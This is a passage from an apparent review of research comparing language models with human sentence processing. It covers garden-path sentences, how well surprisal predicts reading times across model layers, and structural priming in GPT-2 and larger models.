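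These scores barely weaken the claim that syntactic features for both readings exist and influence predictions, because the interventions tested those features directly. They weaken claims that something is absent more. An overlap of 0% between two circuits is weaker evidence that the two tasks share no features when one circuit recovers only 7% of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because any shared features could be among those left out.

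Hanna and Mueller also excluded MV/RR sentences from their main analyses of circuits and readings. After fragments like "The woman shown the mail", Pythia gave little probability to either a full stop or "was". Its most likely next word was "to", which does not distinguish between the two readings. The mechanism behind the MV/RR effects in the 2019 study therefore remains untested.

The same measure is imperfect for the other types because it uses one or two words to represent all the ways a reading can continue. Measuring only "was", for example, leaves out any continuation that begins with another verb. Hanna and Mueller report that larger sets of words made no difference in early trials, since the chosen words were already the most probable. Some of the unambiguous fragments are also unnatural. English writers would normally put a comma after "arrived" in "After the politician arrived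 the bill", which may explain why Pythia had no clear preference for "was" even in that fragment.

### Features that ignore the preceding words

The results also depend on the sparse autoencoder, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that researchers still debate how useful sparse autoencoders are. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two known faults. An autoencoder can split one concept across several features, or absorb it into narrower ones that are harder to interpret.

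Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors include Mueller, identify a possible cause in *Priors in Time*. A standard sparse autoencoder processes the state at each word separately, as if neighbouring states were unrelated. In real models, the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a state. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each state into two parts:

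x_t = predictable part + new part

An attention mechanism estimates the predictable part from the states of earlier words. A sparse autoencoder then encodes the rest, which is the information the current word adds.

The study compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B using 50 garden-path sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, and 50 unambiguous counterparts like "The sailors man the boat". For each sentence, it measured how similar the features at the verb were to those at the subject and the object. These similarities differed sharply between the two kinds of sentence in standard autoencoders, but hardly at all in the predictable part. The study also grouped words by similarity. The predictable part linked "man" to the words it belongs with in the correct parse, whereas standard features tended to follow the misleading parse.

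Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable part captures the correct parse. But this part changes slowly by design, so its stability may instead mean that it barely registers the difference between an ambiguous sentence and a clear one. The model also computes the state at "man" before it processes "the boat", so that state cannot reflect the disambiguation. At most, it can already represent "man" as a possible verb, which would fit Hanna and Mueller's finding of parallel readings. The garden-path comparison involved no interventions, and Lubana and colleagues say that causal tests are still needed.

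Their result is most relevant to Hanna and Mueller's negative findings. If standard features handle information from earlier words badly, a search based on them could miss a reanalysis that builds up over several words. Repeating the question experiment with the time-aware features would test this.

### Sentences the model may have read

"The old man the boat" and "The horse raced past the barn fell" appear in textbooks and on many web pages, often with an explanation. A model might therefore recognise these sentences instead of analysing them.

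Memorisation is unlikely to explain a garden-path effect in surprisal, because it would make the effect smaller. A model that had memorised Bever's sentence would assign "fell" a high probability after "barn", and therefore a low surprisal. Memorisation is a bigger problem when researchers ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical or what it means, since the answer may have been in the model's training data.

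The usual precaution is to write new sentences. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) did this in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, where GPT models simulated people judging whether sentences were grammatical. The largest model still reproduced the human result. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) used 45 sets of sentences with verbs like "hunted", taking 24 from a 2001 study and adding 21 new ones. To vary whether the noun was a plausible object (hunting a deer or a child), they had GPT-4 rate the sentences from 1 to 7 and kept pairs that differed by at least 3 points.

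New sentences rule out recall of the exact words, but not familiarity with the pattern. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for general benchmarks, where rewording a question counters verbatim memorisation but detecting more diffuse memorisation takes genuinely new material. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), models fine-tuned to match human reading times on some garden-path sentences also matched them better on others. Ordinary training text does not include reading times, but the result shows that what a model learns from one garden-path sentence can carry over to another. Lubana and colleagues' new sentences have a further weakness, because GPT-5 wrote them and had probably read the textbook examples.

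Hanna and Mueller's results are harder to attribute to memorised sentences. Pythia's training collection, the Pile, dates from 2020, and the set of sentences they adapted was published in 2022, although individual sentences may be older. They also gave the models only fragments, and changing a single verb changed the models' preferences. Memorising garden-path sentences would not explain why a model responds correctly to both "rejected" and "arrived" in the same position.

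## Reading times: where model surprisal matches people and where it fails

According to surprisal theory, the less probable a word is in its context, the longer it takes to read. To test this, researchers use a language model's probabilities as an estimate of the reader's expectations and check whether they predict how long people spend on each word. These probabilities predict reading times reliably in ordinary text but badly in garden-path sentences, and psycholinguists disagree about whether this failure is due to the models or the theory.

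Researchers need a model because they cannot observe a reader's probabilities. A cloze task gives usable estimates for likely words but not for unlikely ones, as Yoshida, Isono and colleagues note in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. If none of 100 participants continues a sentence with a given word, its probability could be 1 in 200 or 1 in 200,000. Those probabilities correspond to surprisals of about 7.6 and 17.6 bits, and surprisal theory predicts quite different reading times for them.

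### Measuring the fit

In self-paced reading, the reading time is the time between key presses. Eye tracking lets people read normally and records where they look. Its most common measure, gaze duration, is the time the eyes spend on a word before they first leave it.

Long words and rare words take longer to read in any context, and rare words also tend to have high surprisal. To separate these influences, researchers fit a regression that includes all three:

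reading time = b₀ + b₁ · length + b₂ · frequency + b₃ · surprisal + error

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, also include the same properties of the two preceding words, because a difficult word often slows readers on the words after it, an effect called spillover. They fit the regression with and without the current word's surprisal. Then they compare the log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each regression makes the observed reading times:

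Gain = (log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it) / number of words

Surprisal explains little of the time spent on a single word, but the evidence that it matters is strong. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, combined eight English reading corpora with ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. On text not used to fit the regression, adding surprisal raised the log-likelihood of the reading times by an average of 0.00594 nats per word, which makes each observed time about 0.6% more probable. Over 1,000 words, this adds up to 5.94 nats, making the full set of observed times about 380 times more probable. Surprisal improved the predictions in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and corpus.

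Riccio and Maturo also cite two larger studies. Wilcox and colleagues (2023) found that surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages. Shain and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets and found that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. Halving a word's probability therefore adds the same amount of reading time whether the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/512 to 1/1,024.

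### Why larger models fit worse

Oh and Schuler reported in 2023 that as transformers grow, their surprisal predicts reading times better up to a point, then worse. For years, earlier results had agreed with the idea that a model that predicts text better should also predict readers better, which follows if readers' expectations come from the language they have encountered.

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) reviews later studies, which found that larger models fit worse across four model families and four reading corpora, and also when predicting brain activity. The decline remained when researchers removed the reading corpora from the training text, so memorisation of the passages alone does not explain it. Riccio and Maturo found that fit decreased with model size in 18 of their 24 combinations of model family and corpus.

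Oh and colleagues trace much of the problem to rare words, which large models predict too confidently. Suppose an article about tides contains the word "perigee", the point where the moon is closest to the earth. A small model might give it a probability of 1/4,096, or 12 bits of surprisal. A large model trained on a lot of astronomy might give it 1/16, or 4 bits. Most readers have not read much astronomy and slow down as the small model predicts. On this explanation, the large model fits worse because it has learned more than most readers have, so the worse fit isn't evidence that its knowledge of English is less human.

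### Predictions from intermediate layers

All these studies took surprisal from a model's last layer. The logit lens, a method from 2020, obtains a prediction from an earlier one by skipping the layers in between:

P(w | context, layer l) = softmax(W · norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the hidden state at layer l, and norm rescales it. W is the matrix that the model normally applies to the last layer's state to compute the logits, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because training fits W to the last layer, the logits it produces from early layers can be hard to interpret. The tuned lens adds an adjustment for each layer, trained to make that layer's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Neither lens uses data from readers.

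Kuribayashi and colleagues applied the logit lens to 21 models ranging from 14 million to 66 billion parameters, and the tuned lens to 14 of them. The table shows the gain in fit with the logit lens, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over models. In the Maze task, participants choose the next word from two candidates, so they must process each word fully before moving on.

| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Second fifth | Last fifth |
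|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, Dundee corpus | 16.5 | 17.8 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 31.8 |
| N400, a 2007 dataset | 0.9 | 3.3 | 27.7 |

Early layers usually fit the fast measures best, and late layers the slower ones, though not in every dataset. When Kuribayashi and colleagues compared models by their best layers, the disadvantage of larger models also largely disappeared. They generally fit as well as smaller models or better, except on the Maze data from Natural Stories.

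They conclude that larger models contain human-like predictors in their internal layers. However, early layers may fit reading times well simply because they predict the next word less accurately. Their surprisals resemble those of a model that uses only the preceding word, and their fit improved on the last layer's most for long, infrequent words, where large models are overconfident. Kuribayashi and colleagues offer a related explanation, that limited working memory keeps readers from using the whole context when they first look at a word.

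### Choosing the best layer afterwards

Riccio and Maturo point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset and then measured its fit on the same data. This tends to overstate the fit, because the best layer may have done well partly by chance. The bias grows with the number of layers, and larger models tend to have more. If all layers were equally good and their chance errors were independent, the best of 12 would appear to fit about 1.6 standard errors better than it really does, and the best of 48 about 2.2. Neighbouring layers make similar predictions, so the real inflation must be smaller, but it still favours the claim that larger models fit no worse.

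Luck alone cannot explain the result. Kuribayashi and colleagues counted how many intermediate layers beat the best last-layer result in the same model family. For the billion-parameter models, the share was typically around 80% on the reading data where the size effect had changed most, although it varied widely and was zero in one case.

A fairer test is to choose the layer using some texts and evaluate it on others. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, did this with 12 models and people reading 12 English texts in a second language. They chose a layer using 11 texts, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this for every text. The chosen layer did better than the last layer in 21 of 24 combinations of model and reader group, but the margins were small. The largest improvement reduced the average error in predicted gaze duration from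 about 8.9% to 8.7%. Intermediate layers therefore do have an advantage, but a much smaller one than the earlier comparison suggests.

In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict eye-tracking measures from the whole hidden state at each layer of mGPT, a multilingual model, instead of from a single surprisal value. Each hidden state has 2,048 entries. The table shows how much each predictor reduced the squared error, in square milliseconds, for English readers of one corpus, compared with a regression on basic word properties.

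| Measure | Surprisal, last layer | Best hidden state | Best logit-lens surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation | 2.3 | 17.9 (layer 2) | 2.3 (layer 24) |
| Gaze duration | 40.0 | 57.2 (layer 2) | 41.3 (layer 24) |
| Total time, including rereading | 290.6 | 198.1 (layer 2) | 298.9 (layer 24) |

Hidden states from early layers did better on the early measures in English, but results in Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish were mixed. For gaze duration in Turkish, even the best hidden state did slightly worse than basic word properties alone, while surprisal helped considerably.

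The probes may have succeeded simply by learning that readers linger on certain kinds of word for reasons that length and frequency do not capture, since a state at the second layer probably still contains most of the information about which word it belongs to. When Tsipidi and colleagues shuffled the reading times in the training data, the predictions worsened, which shows that the probes had learned something about reading. But they lacked the resources to repeat the tests on untrained networks, and other work has found that untrained networks reproduce much of the fit of such high-dimensional predictors. Tsipidi and colleagues also picked the best layer after seeing the results, which favours the hidden states and the logit lens over ordinary surprisal.

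Riccio and Maturo asked whether it matters when, on the way through the layers, a model settles on its prediction for a word. They tracked the word's surprisal from layer to layer with the tuned lens and defined its resolution depth as the average position of the changes, weighted by their size:

D = Σ v_i · |s_i − s_(i−1)| / Σ |s_i − s_(i−1)|

Here s_i is the surprisal after layer i, and v_i is the position of layer i's step on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has four layers, so the steps lie at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. One word's surprisal starts at 12 bits and falls to 6, 4, 4 and 4 after the four layers, so D = (6 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.375) / 8 ≈ 0.19. Another word's surprisal also starts at 12 bits but is 12, 12, 10 and 4 after the four layers, so D = (2 × 0.625 + 6 × 0.875) / 8 ≈ 0.81. Both words end at 4 bits, but the second word's surprisal falls in much later layers.

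People read late-resolved words, and the words after them, slightly more slowly than equally surprising words that the model resolved early. Late-resolved words are often short and common, such as "and" or "in". This study selected layers more strictly, using the training data to choose the best single layer and including it in the competing regression. Adding resolution depth still improved the predictions by 0.00026 nats per word (p = 0.001). The gain disappeared when the order of the layers was scrambled, and untrained networks produced no gain.

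But the gain was only about 2% of the gain from surprisal itself, and it varied between corpora. GPT-2's gain depended on a single corpus, as did Pythia's. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight corpora as a sample from all possible ones, the average gain was 0.07 and no longer significant (p = 0.37).

These studies agree that intermediate layers contain information about reading times that the last layer's surprisal leaves out, but they disagree about which layers contain it. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that logit-lens surprisal fit gaze durations best at early layers. Tsipidi and colleagues found that it fit best at late layers, and they saw an advantage for early layers only when they used full hidden states. The gains were smallest in the studies that chose layers without looking at the test data.

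### Eight milliseconds against three hundred

Ordinary text contains few sentences as difficult as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", so a good fit to reading times on ordinary text is weak evidence that surprisal explains reading times on such sentences. Researchers therefore estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds in ordinary sentences, then use that rate to predict how long the same people take to read garden-path sentences. If surprisal theory is right, the rate should be the same for both kinds of sentence.

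Huang and colleagues did this in 2024 with self-paced reading data from 2,000 people. Timkey and colleagues give a simplified version of the calculation for MV/RR sentences. GPT-2's surprisal at "remained" and the two words after it was about 4 bits higher than in the version with "who was", and each bit added about 2 milliseconds in ordinary sentences:

4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms

Readers slowed down by more than 300 milliseconds, nearly 40 times as much. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a 300-millisecond slowdown would require a surprisal difference of 150 bits, so the words would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less probable.

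Self-paced reading combines everything that happens at a word into one reading time, and participants cannot look back. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, used the same sentences with eye tracking. They compared data from 368 readers with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from six kinds of model, including transformers, LSTMs, neural network grammars and models designed to forget part of the context. They analysed cases where readers moved forward from the disambiguating word separately from cases where they looked back, which are called regressions. The table gives the average increase over the unambiguous versions for the three types of garden path.

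| At the disambiguating word | Readers | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Time on the word before looking back | 51 ms | 6 ms |
| Rate of looking back | 92% | 8% |
| Time until moving past the word, after looking back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal explains the time readers spend on routine reading but not the extra time they take to detect and repair a wrong analysis. The contrast in the lower rows is far too large to be an accident of one model. The match in the top row is looser, since the plausible range for readers runs from 6 to 27 milliseconds. In MV/RR sentences, the word after the disambiguating one took 33 milliseconds longer even when readers moved forward, while GPT-2 predicted 11 milliseconds. Separating the occasions this way also removes many of the worst misreadings from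 the top row, so a small effect there is less surprising.

Timkey and colleagues tested whether reading time rises more steeply at high surprisals by matching words instead of fitting a line. They compared disambiguating words in garden-path sentences with words in ordinary sentences that GPT-2 found equally surprising. For words between 12 and 15 bits, the average go-past time for readers who looked back was 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences, measured at the following word to allow for spillover. A curve that predicts reading time from surprisal alone has only one time for each surprisal, so changing its shape cannot account for this difference.

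Using larger or more extensively trained models would not help either, because they predicted smaller garden-path effects and so fit human reading times on these sentences worse.

### Is the model wrong, or the theory?

These failures may occur because reading difficulty depends on more than probability, or because people assign different probabilities to words than the models do. For example, the models might represent more analyses of a sentence at once than people can.

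Timkey and colleagues tested that idea in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* They trained 20 of the neural network grammars whose number of parses an experimenter can set, and varied the limit from 1 to 1,000. Ambiguity raised surprisal at the disambiguating word most when the limit was roughly 2 to 10. At those limits, the correct analysis had often dropped out before the word arrived. With a limit of 1, the parses were so poor that the word was about equally surprising in the ambiguous and unambiguous versions of a sentence.

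None of the limits on the number of parses brought the predictions close to the human slowdown, because the grammars gave "remained" too much probability even under the analysis that rules it out. For ordinary sentences, a tight limit made the predictions worse, and their fit improved as the limit was raised to about 25 parses, so one fixed limit could not explain both kinds of reading.

Yoshida and colleagues searched more directly for any model whose surprisals match human reading times. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to reduce the error in the reading times it predicted for Huang's sentences. A penalty kept the number of milliseconds per bit near its original value. Without it, fine-tuning could have reduced the error by lowering surprisal everywhere else, which would have raised the number of milliseconds per bit. They tested the fine-tuned model on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and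 critical words from those in the training sentences.

| Share of the human slowdown predicted, GPT-2 small | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% |

These figures are for the word after the disambiguating one. The match is incomplete but several times closer than before. Fine-tuning on MV/RR sentences alone raised the predicted slowdown for NP/S sentences from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds, so the model had learned more than the pattern of one construction. The fine-tuned model also predicted reading times in three corpora of ordinary text better than the original did.

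This weakens the argument that surprisal cannot explain garden paths because no existing model's surprisal does, but it does not show that people share the fine-tuned model's expectations. Fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting text, raising its average surprisal by about 0.6 bits per token in one corpus. Because the model was tuned on reading times, its probabilities may now reflect the extra time readers spend on reanalysis, in which case they no longer estimate what readers expect. Comparing them with people's own predictions would settle the question, but a cloze task cannot measure probabilities this low.

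To test whether fine-tuning could fit anything, Yoshida and colleagues repeated it on relative clauses. Readers find the verb harder in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", and many psycholinguists attribute this to memory rather than prediction. The best model captured only 22% of the effect, and in most cases the fit to ordinary text got worse, which suggests some limit to what fine-tuning can do. However, they included the surprisal of preceding words in the garden-path regression but not in this one, so the two tests were not equally easy.

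### Separating structure from words

Another response keeps the idea that readers revise their expectations, but considers only expectations about sentence structure. In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) measure the change in a probability distribution over sentence structures. Hale had earlier proposed surprisal theory.

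In Levy's derivation, surprisal is the size of the change in beliefs about structure and words together. It can be split into two parts:

surprisal = change in beliefs about structure + expected surprisal of the word given the updated structure

"The dog chased the table" is more surprising at its last word than "The dog chased the cat", but the structure is the same, so nearly all the difference belongs to the second part. Zhou and colleagues propose that the first part causes garden-path difficulty. They measure it with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable setting α:

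D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ p(T) · [p(T) / q(T)]^(α − 1), summed over structures T

Here q is the distribution before the word and p the distribution after it. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the relative entropy that Levy used. Larger values of α give more weight to the structures whose probability rose most. If a reader gives the wrong analysis a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, and the next word reverses these probabilities, the relative entropy is 0.8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 2.5 bits. With α = 2, the divergence is log₂(0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1) ≈ 3.0 bits.

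Zhou and colleagues trained a parser to assign probabilities to whole sentence structures while the later words were hidden, and used it to predict Huang's reading times. Their measure was the only one tested that ranked the three garden-path types as readers do, with MV/RR hardest, then NP/Z, then NP/S. Surprisal from a comparable language model predicted that MV/RR and NP/S would be equally hard. But Zhou's measure underestimated the slowdown, and it did not explain why some sentences of a type are harder than others.

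The correct ranking is encouraging but limited evidence, since three types can be ranked in only six ways. The result also depended on choices the theory does not determine. In early trials, a different scheme for drawing the sentence structures often failed to reproduce the human pattern.

### Can any result count against surprisal theory?

Cotterell argues that the dispute has no answer as it stands, because surprisal theory does not specify whose probabilities it is about. For any pattern of reading difficulty, one can construct a language model that fits it perfectly. If d(w) is the difficulty of word w in some context, define

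q(w) = e^(−d(w)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−d) over all possible next words and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprisal of w in nats is then d(w) + log Z, which is the difficulty plus a constant for that context.

If only three words can come next, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, then Z ≈ 0.37 + 0.14 + 0.05 ≈ 0.55, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41 nats, each 0.59 below the difficulty. Log Z differs between contexts, and real experiments compare the same word in two contexts without allowing each context its own constant. A model could still fit the reading times, because experimenters normally measure only one continuation per context. It could give that word whatever probability matches its reading time and spread the rest over words nobody read.

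Cotterell says the theory made testable predictions in the past because researchers assumed that the right model was the one closest to the distribution that produced ordinary text. That assumption implies that better language models should fit reading times better, which Oh and Schuler's finding contradicts. The success of intermediate layers does not resolve this contradiction, since a layer that predicts text worse than the final layer is further from that distribution. Cotterell proposes deriving the model from independent facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory, and never from the reading times it is supposed to explain.

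Yoshida and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own experiment. They suggest restricting how researchers train the model, for instance by using only as much text as a person might encounter. Alternatively, the theory could require that readers hold the distribution over structures in their heads, which brain research could test.

Another paper from July 2026, *surprisal is Not a Theory* by Buxó-Lugo and colleagues, raises a different problem. In Cotterell's summary, the paper argues that surprisal theory describes what readers compute, but testing it requires a particular language model, whose workings affect the result. If the model is a black box, researchers cannot separate its contribution from the theory's. Cotterell replies that every test of such a theory needs a concrete model, and that the paper does not define what makes a transformer, but not a probabilistic grammar,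 a black box.

The two complaints need different remedies. Deriving a model from independent facts about memory would address Cotterell's complaint, but the model could still be opaque. Methods that identify what a model's hidden states represent would reduce opacity without showing which model resembles a human reader.

### Fit to readers as evidence about the model

GPT-2's surprisal is 4 bits higher in the ambiguous MV/RR sentences, which is evidence that its predictions depend on the ambiguity, regardless of how long people take to read the sentences. The 292 milliseconds of slowdown that surprisal doesn't predict are a fact about readers, or about the assumption that links surprisal to reading times.

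Because of Levy's causal bottleneck, a model's good fit to reading times reveals little about how it represents sentences. The eye-tracking study shows how weak the connection between fit and representation is in practice. The neural network grammars build explicit sentence structures, yet they predicted garden-path effects about as large as those predicted by models that don't.

After fine-tuning, GPT-2 small predicted 73% of readers' slowdown on main-verb/reduced-relative (MV/RR) sentences, up from 7%, but its accuracy on a standard set of grammatical minimal pairs fell from 82% to 80%. Fine-tuning therefore cannot have improved the fit by supplying grammatical knowledge the model lacked.

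Surprisal's failure to match human rereading tells us even less about the model, since a left-to-right transformer has no obvious counterpart to looking back. The model may still represent both analyses of an ambiguous sentence, as the syntactic features Hanna and Mueller found suggest.

Predicting reading times from a model's intermediate layers reveals somewhat more, because it shows where in the model information is located. If early hidden states predict first fixations, those states contain information about properties of words that matter to readers. But the model may not use that information as readers do, or at all.

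Yoshida and colleagues did not examine what changed inside GPT-2 during fine-tuning. The model may have come to favor the wrong analysis more strongly, or it may only have learned to assign less probability to verbs in unexpected places. Either change could produce the same predicted reading times, but comparing the model's syntactic features before and after fine-tuning would show which one occurred.

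## Structural priming: reuse of sentence structure

English speakers can describe the same event with a double-object structure ("The boy gave the child a ball") or a prepositional one ("The boy gave a ball to the child"). Bock showed in 1986 that people tend to repeat whichever structure they have recently used or heard, even in a sentence about something else. Psycholinguists call this structural priming. The earlier sentence is the prime and the later one is the target, as in semantic priming, but the structure carries over rather than the meaning.

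In a 1998 experiment by Pickering and Branigan, participants completed sentence fragments. "The racing driver gave the torn overall…" is naturally completed with a prepositional phrase such as "to his mechanic", while "The racing driver gave the helpful mechanic…" is naturally completed with a second object such as "a wrench". Participants then tended to use the same structure to complete "The patient showed…". The prime and target shared no nouns or verbs, so participants must have represented something else that "gave the torn overall to his mechanic" has in common with "showed his hand to the nurse". Researchers take this as evidence that people represent sentence structure separately from particular words.

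Those two phrases also share the word "to" and the order of the thing and its recipient, so Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, call the effect structural rather than syntactic priming. At least in people, the effect doesn't depend on repeating words like "to". Nonsense such as "the waitress brunks the book to the monk" primes people about as strongly as ordinary sentences do.

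Structural priming has two main explanations. On the residual activation account, a structure stays active for a while after use, which makes it easier to use again. On the error-driven learning account, people constantly predict what comes next and adjust their expectations when they are wrong, with larger adjustments after larger errors.

Suppose a speaker expects "gave" to take the prepositional structure 20% of the time and the double-object structure 80% of the time. The prediction error is then 0.8 for a prepositional sentence and 0.2 for a double-object sentence, so under error-driven learning the prepositional sentence should be the stronger prime. Psycholinguists have found this pattern in people and call it the inverse frequency effect. The standard residual-activation account does not predict it, because under that account a structure should stay equally active however surprising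 it was. Both processes may contribute to priming.

### Training on the prime or leaving it in the context

Language models have no equivalent of time passing between sentences, as *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) points out, so researchers must decide what counts as recent exposure. They can briefly train the model on the prime, which resembles error-driven learning, or put the prime in its context, which resembles residual activation.

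In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) primed LSTMs by fine-tuning them on sentences with one structure, then measured how far surprisal fell on new sentences. If training on clauses like "the gazelle that the lion ate" lowers surprisal more for "the song the girl wrote" than for "the girl that wrote the song", the network presumably treats clauses with a missing object as similar, with or without "that". Repeating the comparison for many pairs of structures shows how the network organises them. The LSTMs showed priming for several types of relative clause.

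In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) argue that this test overestimates how much syntax networks represent. Sentences with the same structure also tend to share superficial word patterns, and a network could adapt to those patterns alone.

Sinclair and colleagues raise a problem with how Prasad's team measured priming. The team compared the effect of one prime on two different targets, using perplexity, which rises with average surprisal per word. Perplexity can drop by more when the target is harder to predict. If it drops from 400 to 300 for one sentence and from 40 to 30 for another, both fall by a quarter, but the first drop is ten times as large. Prasad's team corrected for this with a regression that assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, but Sinclair and colleagues found that neither assumption held in their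 own data.

### One target, two primes

Sinclair and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the prime in the context and comparing the same target after two primes:

Priming effect = log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure)

For example, suppose the target "The professor sent the tea to the band" has a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ after "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ after "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". (These probabilities are invented, but whole sentences in the study were typically about this improbable.) With natural logarithms, the priming effect is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. This is the difference between the target's two surprisals, so the target's own difficulty cancels out. Misra and colleagues used the same kind of measure for semantic priming.

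Experiments have to test both structures. If prepositional primes made every sentence more probable, prepositional targets would appear to show priming, but double-object targets would show a negative effect. Only a positive effect for both structures is clear evidence that the model responds to the structure the prime and target share. The smallest version of DialoGPT, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on dialogue, failed this test because passive primes made active targets more probable than active primes did.

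The researchers generated about 1.3 million pairs of primes and targets from templates, covering active and passive sentences as well as the two ways of describing giving. In the main set, the prime and target share no nouns or verbs, and none of their words are associated with each other in human word-association norms. Function words also differ where possible, so one sentence may use "a" or "for" where the other uses "the" or "to".

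GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL showed priming for all four structures. Without priming, the target would be more probable after the matching prime in 50% of cases. In GPT-2 large, the figure was 60.5% for active sentences, 65.4% for prepositional objects, 72.1% for double objects and 81.0% for passives. The researchers then varied the sentences to find out what the effect depends on.

| Change to the sentences | Priming in GPT-2 large | Priming in people |
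|---|---|---|
| Words related in meaning | Stronger, least so for prepositional targets | Stronger |
| Same verb in both | Much stronger | Stronger |
| Same "a", "the", "to" and similar words | Much stronger; the largest increase for active and double-object targets | Does not depend on them |
| Implausible prime ("The newspaper grabbed the pot") | Weaker for passives and double objects; negative for the other two | About the same |
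| Longer noun phrases ("A lady with a red bag chased a minister") | Weaker in several cases, but still positive | About the same |

The last row is the best evidence that the model represents more than a sequence of word classes, since adding "with a red bag" changes the sequence but not the overall structure. However, each sentence had at most one longer noun phrase, so most of the sequence stayed the same. The implausible primes are a problem for the claim that the structure is abstract, because if GPT-2 represented structure separately from meaning, implausible sentences should prime as well as plausible ones.

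Priming also weakened when other sentences came between the prime and the target, and grew when the model read several primes in a row, up to five. Both effects also occur in people. Some of the growth could come from the longer context, because the researchers compared several matching primes with a single non-matching one.

A lack of priming is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned sentence structure. Sinclair and colleagues found no notable priming in Gulordava's LSTM or in Google's larger one, but both could link a filler to its gap within a sentence. Both had been trained on text with the sentences in random order, so their training didn't reward carrying information from one sentence to the next.

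### How much comes from shared words?

The table suggests a simpler explanation of priming, in which the model mostly repeats words. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) examined this in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, using only the sentences about giving. They tested GPT-2 large and several 7-billion-parameter models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral.

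In the main set, all the models were primed more strongly towards double objects than towards prepositional structures. Only 26 to 38% of items showed a positive effect in both directions. Part of this imbalance comes from words that appear before the two structures differ. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" both begin with "The girl gave the", so those four words don't show which structure is coming. But if a double-object prime raises their log-probability by 0.3 compared with a prepositional prime, this adds 0.3 to the priming effect for double-object targets and subtracts 0.3 from the effect for prepositional targets.

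To separate the two parts, Jumelet and colleagues calculated the effect for each word and added up only the effects from the fifth word on. In the chat version of Llama 2, the correlation between the effects for the two structures weakened from −0.76 to −0.52. The most consistent priming appeared at the start of the second noun phrase, at "to" in one structure and "the" in the other. In people, priming can appear a word or two earlier, at "ball" or "boy".

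In a regression on the remaining effect, shared words predicted priming best, especially shared verbs, prepositions and determiners such as "the". Repeating the nouns also strengthened priming, but only at the repeated nouns. Both the matching and non-matching primes contained those nouns, so the increase depended on their arrangement in the prime as well as on repetition. Repeating the verb had a wider effect because it changed which kind of noun the models predicted next. After "gave the", nouns for people became more probable if the prime had a double object, and nouns for things became more probable if it had a prepositional structure.

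Shared words therefore explain much of the effect in ordinary text, but some priming remains when the prime and target share no words. Even then, a model may represent "for" and "to" similarly because they have similar uses. Priming between languages makes repetition a less likely explanation. Jumelet and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Michaelov and colleagues and a later one by Xiao and colleagues, both of which found that structural priming in models persists across languages. An English prime cannot raise the probability of a Dutch target by repeating "to", because Dutch uses "aan". A multilingual model might still represent "to" and "aan" as near-equivalents, so cross-language priming is stronger evidence against copying than against help from particular words.

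The regression also found an inverse frequency effect. Primes with higher surprisal had larger effects, and double-object priming was stronger with verbs that were more likely to take the prepositional structure. This may explain why double objects primed the models more, whereas prepositional sentences usually prime people more. In the models, most of the verbs were more likely to take the prepositional structure, while some studies find that American English speakers prefer double objects. In both cases, the less expected structure has the larger effect. However, all the factors together explained only about a quarter of the variation in priming.

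### Priming in generated text

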